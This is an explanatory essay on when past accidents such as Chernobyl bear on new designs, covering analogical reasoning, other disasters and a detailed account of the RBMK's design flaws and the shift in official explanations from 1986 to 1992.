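# Reasoning from past accidents: when disasters such as Chernobyl do and do not apply to new designs

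## What an accident analogy claims, and the reactor terms needed to test one

An accident analogy treats a past accident as evidence about another system. Engineers, regulators and campaigners argue this way about aircraft, oil rigs, tower blocks and software, but the most familiar cases concern nuclear power, and the accident is usually Chernobyl. On 26 April 1986, reactor number 4 of the Chernobyl plant, in what was then Soviet Ukraine, surged in power during a test and exploded, spreading radioactive material over much of Europe. People who oppose a new reactor say it could be another Chernobyl, and its supporters answer that Chernobyl cannot happen here because the Soviet reactor was a different machine with different people in charge.

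The answer is also an argument by analogy, though it sounds like a refusal to make one. Both speakers compare the same two reactors, but they disagree about whether the similarities or the differences are decisive. Neither can justify their position without knowing what made the Soviet reactor explode.

The source accident is the past accident, and the target design is the new or different system being compared with it. The mechanism is the chain of causes that produced the accident, stated specifically enough that one can check whether another system has it. "Soviet carelessness" is not yet a mechanism, because an inspector could not determine whether a reactor in Ohio had it.

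### The form of the argument

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an analogical argument has two premises and a conclusion. One thing resembles another in certain known respects; it also has some further feature; so the other thing has that feature as well, or one like it. For accidents the argument runs:

- The system in the source accident had features F, and the outcome was O.
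- The target design has features F.
- So expect O in the target design.

The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, and no one has found a rule that separates good arguments of this form from bad ones by their form alone. The philosopher Peter Achinstein used swans to show why. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but this gives us no reason to think that line segments of equal length do too, because the shared logical rules have no bearing on why swans flock.

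Three terms help keep track of the similarities and differences between two systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces them to John Maynard Keynes, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse used them in the 1960s. The positive analogy is everything the two systems are known to share, the negative analogy is everything in which they are known to differ, and the neutral analogy is what we know about the source but have not yet checked in the target. For example, Chernobyl and an ordinary American plant both split uranium to make steam (positive), but only the Soviet reactor had a graphite core (negative). When a design exists only on paper, much of the analogy is neutral, usually including the feature in dispute.

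How much evidence an analogy needs also depends on whether the speaker means to show that an outcome is probable or only that it is worth investigating. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants, since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis. The logician Susan Stebbing found this suggestive because Reid concluded so little, though John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we knew so little about the planets. People who say "This could be another Chernobyl" are often making a similarly modest claim, that somebody should check. That claim needs little evidence, but it becomes misleading when people repeat it as if it established how likely such an accident is.

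### Which likenesses count

Counting likenesses and subtracting differences is a poor way to judge an analogy, because there is no natural way to count them ("nuclear" could be one likeness or fifty) and most have nothing to do with the outcome. Mill's view implies such a count, since he thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds a little to the probability of the conclusion.

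According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), two cases are analogous when their parts stand in the same relations to each other (structural similarity), whether or not the parts themselves look alike (surface similarity). *Learning How to Learn from Disasters through a Comparative Dichotomy Analysis* (Iglesias-Mendoza, Yunusa-Kaltungo and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example. The Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 has an obvious similarity to the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, since both put oil in the sea. In one respect, though, it was closer to Apollo 13, the moon mission that lost its oxygen supply in 1970, because in both cases people had to manage failing equipment that nobody could go and look at.

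People are not good at finding such cases unprompted. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue for a course of action, and a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, offered a useful parallel. 70% of them used the film when the new situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Recalling films is very different from licensing reactors, and people get better at spotting relations as they gain expertise in a field. Still, the result is a reason to distrust the accident that comes to mind first, such as Chernobyl, which people think of because the new design is also called a reactor.

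Structure alone is not enough either, because some causes work against the outcome, and a target that lacks one of them may be more prone to that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the search for life on Mars. Microbes survive in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they survived on Mars. Mars today is bitterly cold, which makes it more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But the microbes live in those lakes in spite of the cold, so ancient Mars is the better candidate even though it is less similar. Likewise, if the source accident happened in a plant with a strong outer building and the target design has none, that difference should increase concern about the target.

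Hesse wanted the shared features to be causally connected with the outcome, and wanted no essential difference between the two cases. This is close to what an engineer would ask for. Its weakness is that which differences are essential depends on the question. Apollo 13 may be a better guide than the Exxon Valdez for someone trying to close a leaking well a mile under water, but it is useless for someone cleaning beaches, who should be looking at the Exxon Valdez.

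Paul Bartha's 2010 version deals with this by requiring an explanation of how the known features produced the outcome in the source case. The next step is to check whether the target is known to lack any feature used in that explanation. All other features can be ignored, however striking they are. British judges reasoned this way in 1932, when the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable for a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, partly because the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. Another court later extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair brought down a lift. But a workman hurt by a defective crane lost his case, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Cranes look far more like lifts than ginger beer does, but the reasoning had depended on the chance to inspect.

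John Norton, a philosopher of science, objects that facts about the particular case, rather than any general scheme of this sort, determine whether an analogy holds. For accidents, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Bartha's test identifies which facts to gather but does not supply them.

A causal explanation is not always available. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled laboratory electricity, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no mechanism behind the shared properties, and he ended it by calling for a test, "Let the experiment be made." With reactors and rockets, the experiment may be the accident itself, which is why explaining the last accident is so important.

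### Organisations, and the habit of finding differences

The same reasoning applies to the people who run the machines. *General organisational learning* (Toft and Reynolds, 2005) draws on interviews and uses the term "organisational isomorphism" (isomorphism means sameness of form) for the likeness that lets one organisation learn from another's disaster. It has four types. In event isomorphism, two incidents look quite different but create the same hazard. Cross-organisational isomorphism holds between separate firms in one industry, such as two airlines. Common-mode isomorphism holds between firms in different industries that use the same component, material or procedure. Self-isomorphism holds inside one large organisation whose branches all do the same work, so a failure in one depot can recur in another. The aim is what Toft and Reynolds call active foresight, which means seeing a possible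 cause of disaster and acting on it.

*Learning from disasters*, a 2023 paper on terrorism and the pandemic, states that any failure in one system can occur in another that shares similar characteristics. This principle is too broad without Bartha's condition, since any two organisations share some characteristics. The four versions of the principle still suggest where to look. For example, staff at a chemical works who read only about other chemical works will miss a hospital's trouble with the same valve.

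People often disregard information about an accident even when it is available to them. Richard Cook and David Woods, in *Distancing Through Differencing*, studied a chemical fire in the clean room of a large high-technology manufacturing plant. The fire broke out during maintenance on a process machine, and safety systems detected it and put it out by cutting off the flow of reactants. It was a precursor, an earlier and less harmful event that shows part of the mechanism of a worse one. The organisation was well run by almost any standard, yet its managers, safety officers and workers took a narrow view of the fire. People who review such an event dwell on differences, real or imagined, between the place, people and circumstances where it happened and their own. Cook and Woods named this habit distancing through differencing. One case cannot show how common the habit is, but this one shows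 that it can occur without bad faith and in a well-run company.

The European Safety, Reliability and Data Association (ESReDA), a non-profit body that collects accident research, treats the same attitude as a symptom. Its *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015) says reviewers should listen for the remark "that couldn't happen to us" when it comes without an explanation. With a good explanation, the remark may be correct. ESReDA also concedes that learning across industries is hard, because a written account of an accident always loses some context and the reader has to translate what is left.

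One of the two ways to go wrong is mistaken transfer, which means applying a lesson to a design that lacks the conditions that made it true. In 1972 a train caught fire in Japan's Hokuriku tunnel. Standing instructions told drivers to stop at once when the control panel showed a fire, which was a sound rule on open track because the wind of a moving train carries flames from one wagon to the next. The driver obeyed and stopped inside the tunnel, and 30 people died. Iglesias-Mendoza and colleagues judge that many of the passengers would have lived had he driven on into the open air.

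Mistaken dismissal is rejecting a lesson because of differences that do not affect the mechanism. In 2004 Norway's Police Directorate recommended closing the street beside the main government offices in Oslo, because a car bomb could be left by the entrance. The street was still open on 22 July 2011, when Anders Behring Breivik left a bomb there and then shot young people at a summer camp, killing 77 people in all. *Learning from disasters* attributes much of the delay to a belief that "it does not happen here". That is hard to prove, and slow administration would explain much of it. But if anyone did hold that belief, it was a mistaken dismissal, because Norway was more peaceful than most countries but that did not prevent a vehicle from reaching the entrance.

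### Five things people carry over

"The lessons of Chernobyl" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

A claim about a physical mechanism is the easiest to check, because the evidence comes from the target design's own drawings, calculations and component tests. For the mechanism to operate, each step in the sequence has to be present in that design, or something else has to have the same effect. One missing step may be enough to stop the sequence, but only if there is no other way around it.

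When a procedure fails, one has to find out what conditions it assumed. At Grenfell Tower in London, where 72 residents died in June 2017, the standard advice in a fire was to stay in one's flat and shut the door. That advice suits a fire that starts inside the building and doesn't spread. This fire began in a fourth-floor kitchen, spread to the flammable cladding outside and climbed the building. Iglesias-Mendoza and colleagues note that some residents who ignored the advice escaped. To apply the lesson to another tower, one needs to know what covers its outside walls.

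Organisational patterns seem to apply most widely across different technologies. A policy report from the University of Bristol (2018) compares the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the collapse of a passenger walkway at the port of Ramsgate. The three accidents shared many organisational failures but almost no engineering ones. A typical organisational failure is not acting on warnings. Anderson (2010), in *Managing information*, points out that London Underground had recorded some 800 fires before the one at King's Cross station that killed 31 people in 1987.

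These findings are persuasive, but they have a weakness that the engineering comparisons lack. Engineering X, a safety programme linked to Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, chose the disasters for a similar study partly by how far their investigators had identified organisational and cultural deficiencies. Disasters chosen that way will share such deficiencies. Investigators also have some freedom in where they stop tracing causes. The historian of science Peter Galison read reports on air accidents and found that their explanations tended both towards a single critical act at one place and towards the culture of a whole organisation. There is also mostly no control group, which would include railways that had 800 small fires but no disaster like King's Cross. Applying an organisational pattern to another organisation requires evidence from inside that organisation and, ideally, some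 sign that organisations with the pattern have more accidents than those without it.

An accident rate is the number of accidents per unit of operation, such as a flight or a reactor-year. For reactors, the usual figure is the core damage frequency, the expected number of fuel-damaging accidents per reactor per year of operation. Franklin's kind of argument can be used for rates, because a rate can hold for a new system even if nobody knows what mechanism will cause the next accident. But the argument requires a reason to count the new system as part of the old population, and people disagree about whether it belongs there.

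A political reaction depends on institutions and hardly at all on physics. In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez spilled 10.8 million gallons of oil in Alaska, and after years of deadlock Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Earlier spills, off Santa Barbara in 1969 and Nantucket in 1976, had not led to a comprehensive law. In *Complex learning*, Choularton (2001) follows the political scientist Thomas Birkland in calling such disasters focusing events, which change policy only where advocates and established interests are already organised around the issue. Testing an analogy about political reaction therefore requires evidence about lobbies, legislatures and public opinion. Public reaction to Chernobyl could harm a new reactor's prospects even if the reactor were physically incapable of the same accident.

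### One crash, two targets

A 1979 crash shows how much the five can differ. On 25 May, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The engine tore away with its pylon, the strut that fixes it to the wing, and cut the hydraulic lines that held out the slats. These are movable panels on the wing's front edge that give extra lift at low speed, and the ones on that side retracted. The warnings for mismatched slat positions and for an approaching stall also failed. The pilots flew at the speed prescribed for a lost engine, which was too slow for a wing with its slats retracted, and the left wing stalled.

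If the target is every other DC-10, all the links are present, so the physical mechanism carries over. Choularton lists similar failures in Pakistan in 1977, Washington in 1981 and Miami in 1982. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had known of the problem before any of them and put the chance at one in a billion, which is hard to reconcile with those failures. It eventually installed a device to prevent the sequence, which cost a few thousand dollars and took a few hours' work per aircraft.

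An airliner whose slats lock mechanically, and so stay extended when hydraulic pressure is lost, could also lose an engine, but its slats would not retract as a result. It is fair to say of this mechanism that "it cannot happen here", but that claim does not extend to maintenance. American Airlines' mechanics had been removing the engine and pylon in one piece with a forklift truck, which cracked the pylon's mounting, and an airline that handled the second aircraft as roughly could crack its mounting too. Whether the manufacturer would also fail to act on a known fault depends on the firm, not the wing's design. The political reaction affected undamaged aircraft too, because US regulators grounded the DC-10 for more than a month, including aircraft that had not been serviced with a forklift.

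### How a power reactor works

Applying the same test to reactors requires some basic physics. A power reactor produces heat by splitting atoms, a process called fission. When a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron, it usually splits and releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other atoms in a chain reaction. The rest escape from the core or end up in materials that absorb them without splitting.

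Power holds steady when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. Engineers write this average as k. Reactivity measures how far the reaction is from holding steady:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

A reactor's power holds steady at zero reactivity, rises when reactivity is positive, and falls when it is negative. Operators adjust reactivity mainly by sliding neutron-absorbing control rods into or out of the core.

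Most reactors also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. In the usual Western designs, ordinary water both slows the neutrons and carries the heat away. Chernobyl used graphite as the moderator and water for cooling. "Fast" reactors, including those cooled by liquid sodium, have no moderator.

**Delayed neutrons.** In a water-cooled reactor, one generation of neutrons follows another in about a ten-thousandth of a second. If k were 1.001 and no neutrons were delayed, 10,000 generations would multiply the power by about 22,000 (1.001^10,000) in one second, too fast for any operator or motor to control. Reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come out late, by some seconds on average, as fragments of the split atoms decay. As long as the chain reaction depends on these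 delayed neutrons, a k of 1.001 raises power by only a percent or two each second. If reactivity climbs above the delayed share, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply many times over before a rod has moved. For plutonium-239 the delayed share is only about 0.2%, so a core that runs largely on plutonium has a narrower margin.

Changes in the core alter reactivity by themselves, which is called **feedback**, and a coefficient gives the size and direction of each effect. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting, so when rising power heats the fuel, reactivity falls and power is pushed back down. This negative feedback acts almost at once and needs no equipment. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity when coolant turns to vapour or is lost. If water is the moderator, losing it leaves the neutrons too fast to sustain the chain reaction, which dies away.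 In a reactor moderated by graphite, water affects the chain reaction mainly by absorbing some neutrons, so losing it can leave more of them to cause fission. Power then rises and boils more water, which raises power again. Coefficients change with the age of the fuel, the power level and the position of the control rods, so a safe value at full power does not guarantee a safe value during a test at low power.

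A **scram** is an emergency shutdown in which neutron-absorbing rods enter the core, within a few seconds in most designs. The rods must act fast enough, and remove enough reactivity, to stop the fastest rise in power that the reactor can produce.

**Heat after shutdown.** A scram stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive fragments of split atoms keep heating the fuel as they decay. A large reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat in normal operation, around 200 just after shutdown, about 40 after an hour, and about 15 after a day. Without cooling, that is enough to boil off the water and melt the fuel. A reactor can therefore have a serious accident hours after a successful shutdown, even if its void and temperature coefficients are excellent. Chernobyl was a runaway of power, while Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 were failures to remove heat after the chain reaction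 had stopped. A design that rules out the first kind of accident must still include protection against the second.

**Containment** is the structure or set of barriers meant to hold radioactive material in if the core fails. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel or pipes hold the coolant, and in most Western plants a thick, sealed building of steel or concrete surrounds them all. Engineers design the building for particular loads, chiefly the pressure of steam escaping from a broken pipe. A violent power surge in the core is a different load, so someone who argues that Chernobyl does not apply because a new plant has a containment still has to show that the building could withstand the worst surge the plant's core can produce, or that the core cannot produce a violent surge.

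## Chernobyl: what failed, and how the official explanation changed

Between 1986 and 1992, INSAG, the group of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), moved much of the blame for the Chernobyl explosion from the operators to the reactor and the people who had designed and approved it. INSAG wrote its first account, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, in a week, from what Soviet scientists had just told a meeting in Vienna. Its second, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, includes as an annex the findings of a Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl. These findings are more detailed than INSAG's own chapters and often blunter.

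### The reactor

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type with a graphite moderator. Water boiled as it rose through nearly 1,700 separate tubes that held the fuel, and 211 neutron-absorbing rods moved in channels of their own. The core was 7 metres high and almost 12 across, so large that the chain reaction in one part had little influence on distant parts. At full power it produced 3,200 megawatts of heat. (The power levels given here are all for heat, not electricity.)

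The void coefficient depended on the age of the fuel. With a fresh load, losing all the cooling water would have lowered reactivity by about 2β, where β is the delayed-neutron share. But a fresh core held more than 200 fixed absorbers, and the designers let plants remove these as the fuel aged, to get more energy from it. Once the core had settled into routine refuelling, according to INSAG-7, a total loss of coolant would have raised reactivity by 4β to 5β, far beyond the 1β at which the chain reaction no longer depends on delayed neutrons. In April 1986 Unit 4 had one fixed absorber left, while the design documents still gave the void coefficient as negative.

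At high power, the negative feedback from the fuel outweighed the effect of the steam, but below about a fifth of full power the steam had the larger effect, so a rise in power caused a further rise.

The shutdown rods also had a fault. Each had an absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it on a telescopic link. The graphite kept water out of the channel while the absorber was up. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so inserting the rod had more effect when the absorber replaced graphite instead of water. But the graphite was shorter than the core. When an operator raised a rod all the way, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below. A scram pushed the graphite down into the lower stretch of water, which raised reactivity at the bottom of the core before the absorber arrived to lower it. INSAG calls this a positive scram.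 Full insertion took 18 seconds, because the rods fitted closely in their channels and the water slowed them.

A scram's initial effect on reactivity depended on how many control rods were already partly inserted. The operating reactivity margin measures this by expressing the absorption available from inserted rods as a number of standard rods. In calculations made after the accident and cited by Steinberg's commission, a scram with a margin of about 30 rods reduced reactivity strongly. With 15, the minimum in the operating procedures, it reduced reactivity by less than 1β in the first six seconds. With 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

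Yet the control desk had no dial for the margin. A computer some 50 metres away calculated it from about 4,000 readings, which took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators thought the margin was for keeping the power even across the core, and nobody had told them that the scram depended on it.

The RBMK also had only partial containment. Strong compartments enclosed parts of the cooling circuit, and the one around the core could withstand the steam from two burst fuel tubes. If more than two burst at once, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate, which would tear open all the remaining tubes as it rose.

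### The night of 25 to 26 April 1986

The accident happened during a test of a safety feature. If the plant lost its outside electricity, its emergency pumps would have no power until diesel generators started. The designers hoped that a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could power the pumps for those 40 or 50 seconds. Earlier trials had failed because the voltage dropped too fast, and Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the station now had two new voltage regulators. Electrical specialists directed the test, and station staff assumed that it had no bearing on the reactor's safety. They planned to lower the reactor's power to between 700 and 1,000 megawatts, cut off steam to the turbine and see how well the turbine could keep four of the main cooling pumps running.

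Operators began lowering the power soon after 1 a.m. on 25 April. At 2 p.m., with the reactor at half power, they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test programme required. The Kiev grid controller then asked the station to keep generating, which delayed the test. The reactor ran at half power until 11.10 p.m. with its emergency cooling still disconnected.

At 12.28 a.m. an operator switched from one automatic control system to another, and the power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30, or 1% of full power. The drop made the reactor much harder to run because of xenon-135, which strongly absorbs neutrons and forms as other fission products decay. In steady operation, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After a sharp drop in power, xenon keeps forming from material already in the fuel, but few neutrons are left to destroy it, so it builds up. The operators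 compensated by withdrawing more control rods, and by about 1 a.m. they had brought the reactor back to 200 megawatts, but they did not raise the power further.

They then started two more pumps, so that all eight were running instead of the usual six. The extra flow left very little steam in the core, and the water was entering it only about 3°C below boiling point, so a small increase in power could produce a lot of new steam, especially near the bottom. At 1:22:30 the station's computer stored readings from which engineers at another plant later calculated a margin of eight rods.

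The test began at 1:23:04, when the valves closed and cut off the turbine's steam. As the turbine slowed, the four pumps it was driving slowed too, and the flow through the core fell by 10 to 15% over 35 seconds. The automatic controls compensated for this. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the scram button, and the rods started down from the top of the core.

Three seconds later, alarms showed power above 530 megawatts and climbing too fast. Power surged at the bottom of the core, where graphite was replacing water. Fuel there broke up, and its hot fragments turned the surrounding water to steam, which added reactivity and burst the tubes. The pressure lifted the cover plate, tore the remaining tubes and jammed the control rods about halfway down. Soviet scientists calculated in 1986 that power had reached 100 times the normal maximum within four seconds. The operating log entry for 1:24 records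 severe shocks.

Some doubt remains about what set off the surge. INSAG-7 says that steam from the slowing flow probably added some reactivity and that the rods were probably decisive. Steinberg's commission judged the steam's contribution before the scram negligible and named pressing the scram button as the initiating event. Soviet institutes agreed that the rods had shifted the power downwards, but the institute that designed the reactor calculated that this alone would not have broken the fuel, and suspected other factors such as failing pumps. The commission was unconvinced because such calculations were extremely sensitive to the starting conditions. Varying the initial power distribution by 20% changed the number of fuel assemblies that reached breaking point from 5 to 40.

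INSAG declined to say which weakness destroyed the reactor, because any one of several could have done so. This position is sensible for comparisons with other designs, because a new reactor has to be free of all these weaknesses, whichever one triggered the accident.

### How the operators came to take the blame

Some Soviet specialists identified the rod fault within days. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led a safety group at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the body responsible for the RBMK's physics, wrote to its director that the core's design had caused the accident, not the staff's actions. That year the institute compared 13 proposed explanations, including sabotage and a hydrogen explosion, with the recorded data and found that only the effect of the rods fitted. But in June an official council chaired by the institute's director attributed the accident entirely to staff errors,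 and in August the Soviet delegation told the Vienna meeting that the main cause was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations.

Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that he still did not know why. He noted that in June the Politburo had reached a fairly objective view that emphasized the designers' errors. He guessed that the ministry in charge of the reactor then persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

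INSAG found the Soviet account plausible and, according to INSAG-1, did not look for another. INSAG-1 described the positive void coefficient and the slow rods but concluded that a "series of wilful violations of procedure" had been the major factor. The Soviet delegation had not mentioned the positive scram. Analysts abroad then struggled to reproduce the surge from steam alone and began to suspect the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the positive scram at a conference in 1987.

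Steinberg's commission began work in 1990. The design institutes refused to give it the plant's recorded data, so it used the evidence from the criminal case, which was radioactively contaminated and kept in a separate room at the Supreme Court.

A public clue came much earlier, less than six weeks after the accident, when the authorities announced modifications to every RBMK. The changes included extra fixed absorbers, a margin of 43 to 48 rods and a rule that rods stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core. The commission remarked that such measures were inconsistent with an accident caused entirely by staff. Other accidents can be checked the same way, by comparing what the owners repair with what they say went wrong.

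### The claims of 1986, one by one

| INSAG's claim in 1986 | The finding by 1992 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts. | No such rule existed, though INSAG thought there should have been one. The claim came from remarks by Soviet experts after the meeting. |
| An operator's error let the power fall to 30 megawatts. | The cause is unknown. INSAG no longer called it an operator error as such. |
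| Running all eight pumps broke station procedure. | No document forbade it, but the flow through some pumps was above the limit. |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling violated procedure. | The chief engineer could authorise it, and did. It played no part in the accident. (Steinberg's commission still counted it as a violation.) |
| Operators disabled the scram for low water in the steam drums. | It still worked, at a lower setting. They had failed to switch to the stricter one. |
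| A printout warned the operator that too few rods were in, and he carried on. | Nobody in the control room had the figure. Engineers calculated it afterwards. |
| Operators blocked a scram that would have saved the reactor when the turbine stopped. | Procedures required the block at low power. That scram might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute sooner. |
| Operators ran the reactor with too small a margin of inserted rods. | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised, because it raised the void coefficient and made a scram add reactivity. |

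The claim about the blocked scram shows how much the explanation had changed. In 1986 INSAG believed that the emergency rods would have ended the surge "regardless of all other circumstances" if the operators had left the automatic trips connected. That belief is reasonable for most reactors, but at Unit 4 that night any scram would have inserted the same faulty rods into the same unstable core.

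INSAG-7 still faulted the operators, calling some of their actions "most ill judged". It criticized most harshly the decision to change the test. When the operators could not get the reactor back to 700 megawatts, they "did not stop and think", but changed the plan on the spot and went ahead at 200. They had also raised nearly all the control rods so far that even properly designed ones would have been slow to act. Disconnecting the emergency cooling had no effect on the accident, but INSAG took the long hours at half power without it as a sign that the station treated its safety systems lightly.

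The biggest change in the official explanation was the greater attention to people and institutions other than the plant's operators. INSAG wrote that it had made little reference to the regulatory framework in 1986. Steinberg's commission now found that the design violated nine articles of the Soviet Union's own 1974 nuclear safety rules, and that nobody had listed or justified the departures, although the rules required both. Until 1984, the nuclear safety regulator had been a division of the ministry responsible for the RBMK's design. INSAG had introduced the term "safety culture" in its first report, mostly with plant operation in mind. In its second, it found safety culture no less deficient among designers, manufacturers and regulators.

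The commission also cites psychological studies, from before and after the accident, which found that the plant's personnel were fairly typical of staff at Soviet nuclear plants. This counts against the explanation that the crew was unusually reckless, though it leaves open whether Soviet crews in general took more risks than crews elsewhere.

### Dyatlov's objection

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who wrote the test programme and was in the control room that night, thought INSAG had not gone nearly far enough. He had suffered severe radiation injuries and spent almost four years in prison. In a reply that Nuclear Engineering International printed in 1995, he accused INSAG of repeating its old verdict because it felt bound by its first report.

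Dyatlov mainly disputed the order of events. INSAG wrote that the scram came just before a sharp rise in power and may have been the decisive contribution, which suggested to Dyatlov that some other surge was already on its way. He wrote that an operator pressed the button in calm conditions, to shut down the reactor because the work was finished, and that the emergency rods caused the explosion rather than merely contributing to it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the commission found no sign of a surge in the data recorded before the scram, and nothing that required anyone to intervene.

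He also denied that 700 megawatts had ever been a safety limit. He had put the figure in the programme himself because he expected to test some steam valves first, and they needed that much power. After the power dropped, he settled for 200 megawatts because it was enough for the turbine test and the regulations allowed it, and not, as INSAG believed, because the reactor could go no higher.

He calculated how much the missing rods contributed to the void effect. The procedures allowed a margin of 15 rods, so the operators were responsible for the fall from 15 to 8. According to a published estimate, those seven rods added about 0.14 percentage points of reactivity to the void effect, which was already 2.5 to 3%. If that is right, the operators' violation accounted for only about a twentieth of the void effect.

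The calculation is useful but incomplete, because it covers the void effect but not the scram. According to the commission's figures, a scram was weak at first with a margin of 15 rods, but with a margin of 7 it added reactivity for eight seconds, so withdrawing the extra rods probably mattered a good deal. Dyatlov answered that if the rods had been properly designed, no arrangement of them could have made a scram add reactivity, and that nobody could expect operators to compensate for a fault they had never heard of. His argument is persuasive about blame but less so about the decision to continue, since a crew that has just lost control of the power for reasons it does not understand has grounds to stop, whether or not it knows about the rods.

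### Warnings from other RBMKs

Unlike the operators, the designers had already had warnings from other reactors of the same type. From 1973 onwards, engineers measured the void coefficient at the first RBMK power station, near Leningrad. On Unit 1, the void effect rose from −0.22β with 211 fixed absorbers in the core to +5.1β with 32. On 30 November 1975, an accident at that unit destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. The staff had been running the reactor with a reactivity margin well below 15 rods, and a ministry commission evidently suspected the design, because in 1976 it called for faster emergency protection against the void effect. According to Dyatlov, it also recommended a lower void coefficient and different rods. The ministry did not tell the managers of other RBMKs the real causes of the accident, and the operators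 at Chernobyl did not know them.

In 1982 fuel failed at Chernobyl's Unit 1. INSAG listed this failure and the Leningrad accident as signs of major weaknesses in the RBMK, and found that the two events had led to very limited changes at most.

The clearest warning came in late 1983, when physicists directly observed the positive scram while starting up new RBMKs at Ignalina in Lithuania and, at about the same time, at Chernobyl's Unit 4. In December the Kurchatov Institute warned that a scram after a drop in power could add reactivity, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief design organisation told every RBMK station that it would limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150, but it never did. The limit might not have been enough anyway, since the commission estimated that it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

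INSAG attributed the inaction to a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise. It wrote that those conditions did arise "in almost every detail" on the night of the accident.

This dismissal was mistaken, and unusual because nobody could point to a difference in design. Ignalina's reactor was a more powerful version of the same type, and Unit 4 had itself shown the effect. The dismissal depended entirely on a forecast of how people would run the reactors, which had little evidence to support it. The designers had no calculations or measurements of the void coefficient below half power, and had set no lower limit on power. The commission also described how a reactor could reach the same state without anyone breaking a rule. If a reactor at full power, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, automatically cut its power to 200 or 300 megawatts because of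 a fault elsewhere, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 within about an hour. From then on, any attempt to shut the reactor down could have ended as it did at Unit 4.

Milder instances may also have occurred. Dyatlov wrote that operators had sometimes seen excess-power alarms just after a scram and had taken them for false signals because they made no sense. Volkov's report, which the commission quotes, also mentions repeated signals of this kind. If these signals came from brief power surges, part of the mechanism had been occurring in RBMKs for years.

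The Soviet Union could also have learned from the American accident at Three Mile Island. In 1986 INSAG credited the RBMK's designers with improvements made after they reviewed that accident. In the foreword to INSAG-7, however, the IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on its lessons. The lessons he named were to study operating experience systematically, strengthen training and technical support at the plant, and pay attention to how people and machines work together. None of these depends on the type of reactor. The Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl*, a fortieth-anniversary essay, adds that technical information about Three Mile Island was classified in the Soviet Union. Engineers without access to that information could not judge whether the accident applied to their own reactors.

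### Which Chernobyl to learn from

The simple lesson drawn from Chernobyl in 1986 was that the operators had broken the rules. A foreign utility whose own crews followed procedures could therefore conclude that the accident did not apply to it. According to the introduction to Steinberg's interview, Western nuclear spokesmen repeated the Soviet emphasis on human error while stressing how different their own reactors were.

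The 1992 explanation implies that a disciplined crew is not enough to make a reactor safe. One also has to ask whether losing coolant raises power, whether a scram lowers reactivity from its first moment in every state the reactor can reach, and whether operators can see the quantities on which the scram depends. The organisational questions change too, and the most revealing is whether news of a fault at one plant reaches the people who run the others. A plant with an RBMK's physics and obedient operators would pass a test based on the 1986 explanation but fail one based on the 1992 explanation. A sloppy crew would fail the 1986 test, but their plant may still pass the 1992 test if it has a strongly negative void coefficient, at least for this kind of accident.

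The two INSAG reports differ less than people remembered. The first recommendation in INSAG-1 was already that designs should be as invulnerable as possible to operator error and deliberate violations. But Steinberg thinks the Soviet version stuck with the public because the second report reached few people outside the industry.

The later account has held up so far. Steinberg said that 30 years after INSAG-7 he had seen no official refutation of it, although he considers the phase after the explosion almost unstudied. Articles for the fortieth anniversary in 2026 mostly restate the account with different emphasis. Nuclear Engineering International puts the design flaws first and says the operators pushed the plant into an unstable state, while the Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses overconfidence, poor sharing of information and the silencing of contrary views. Neither offers a new analysis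 of the physics.

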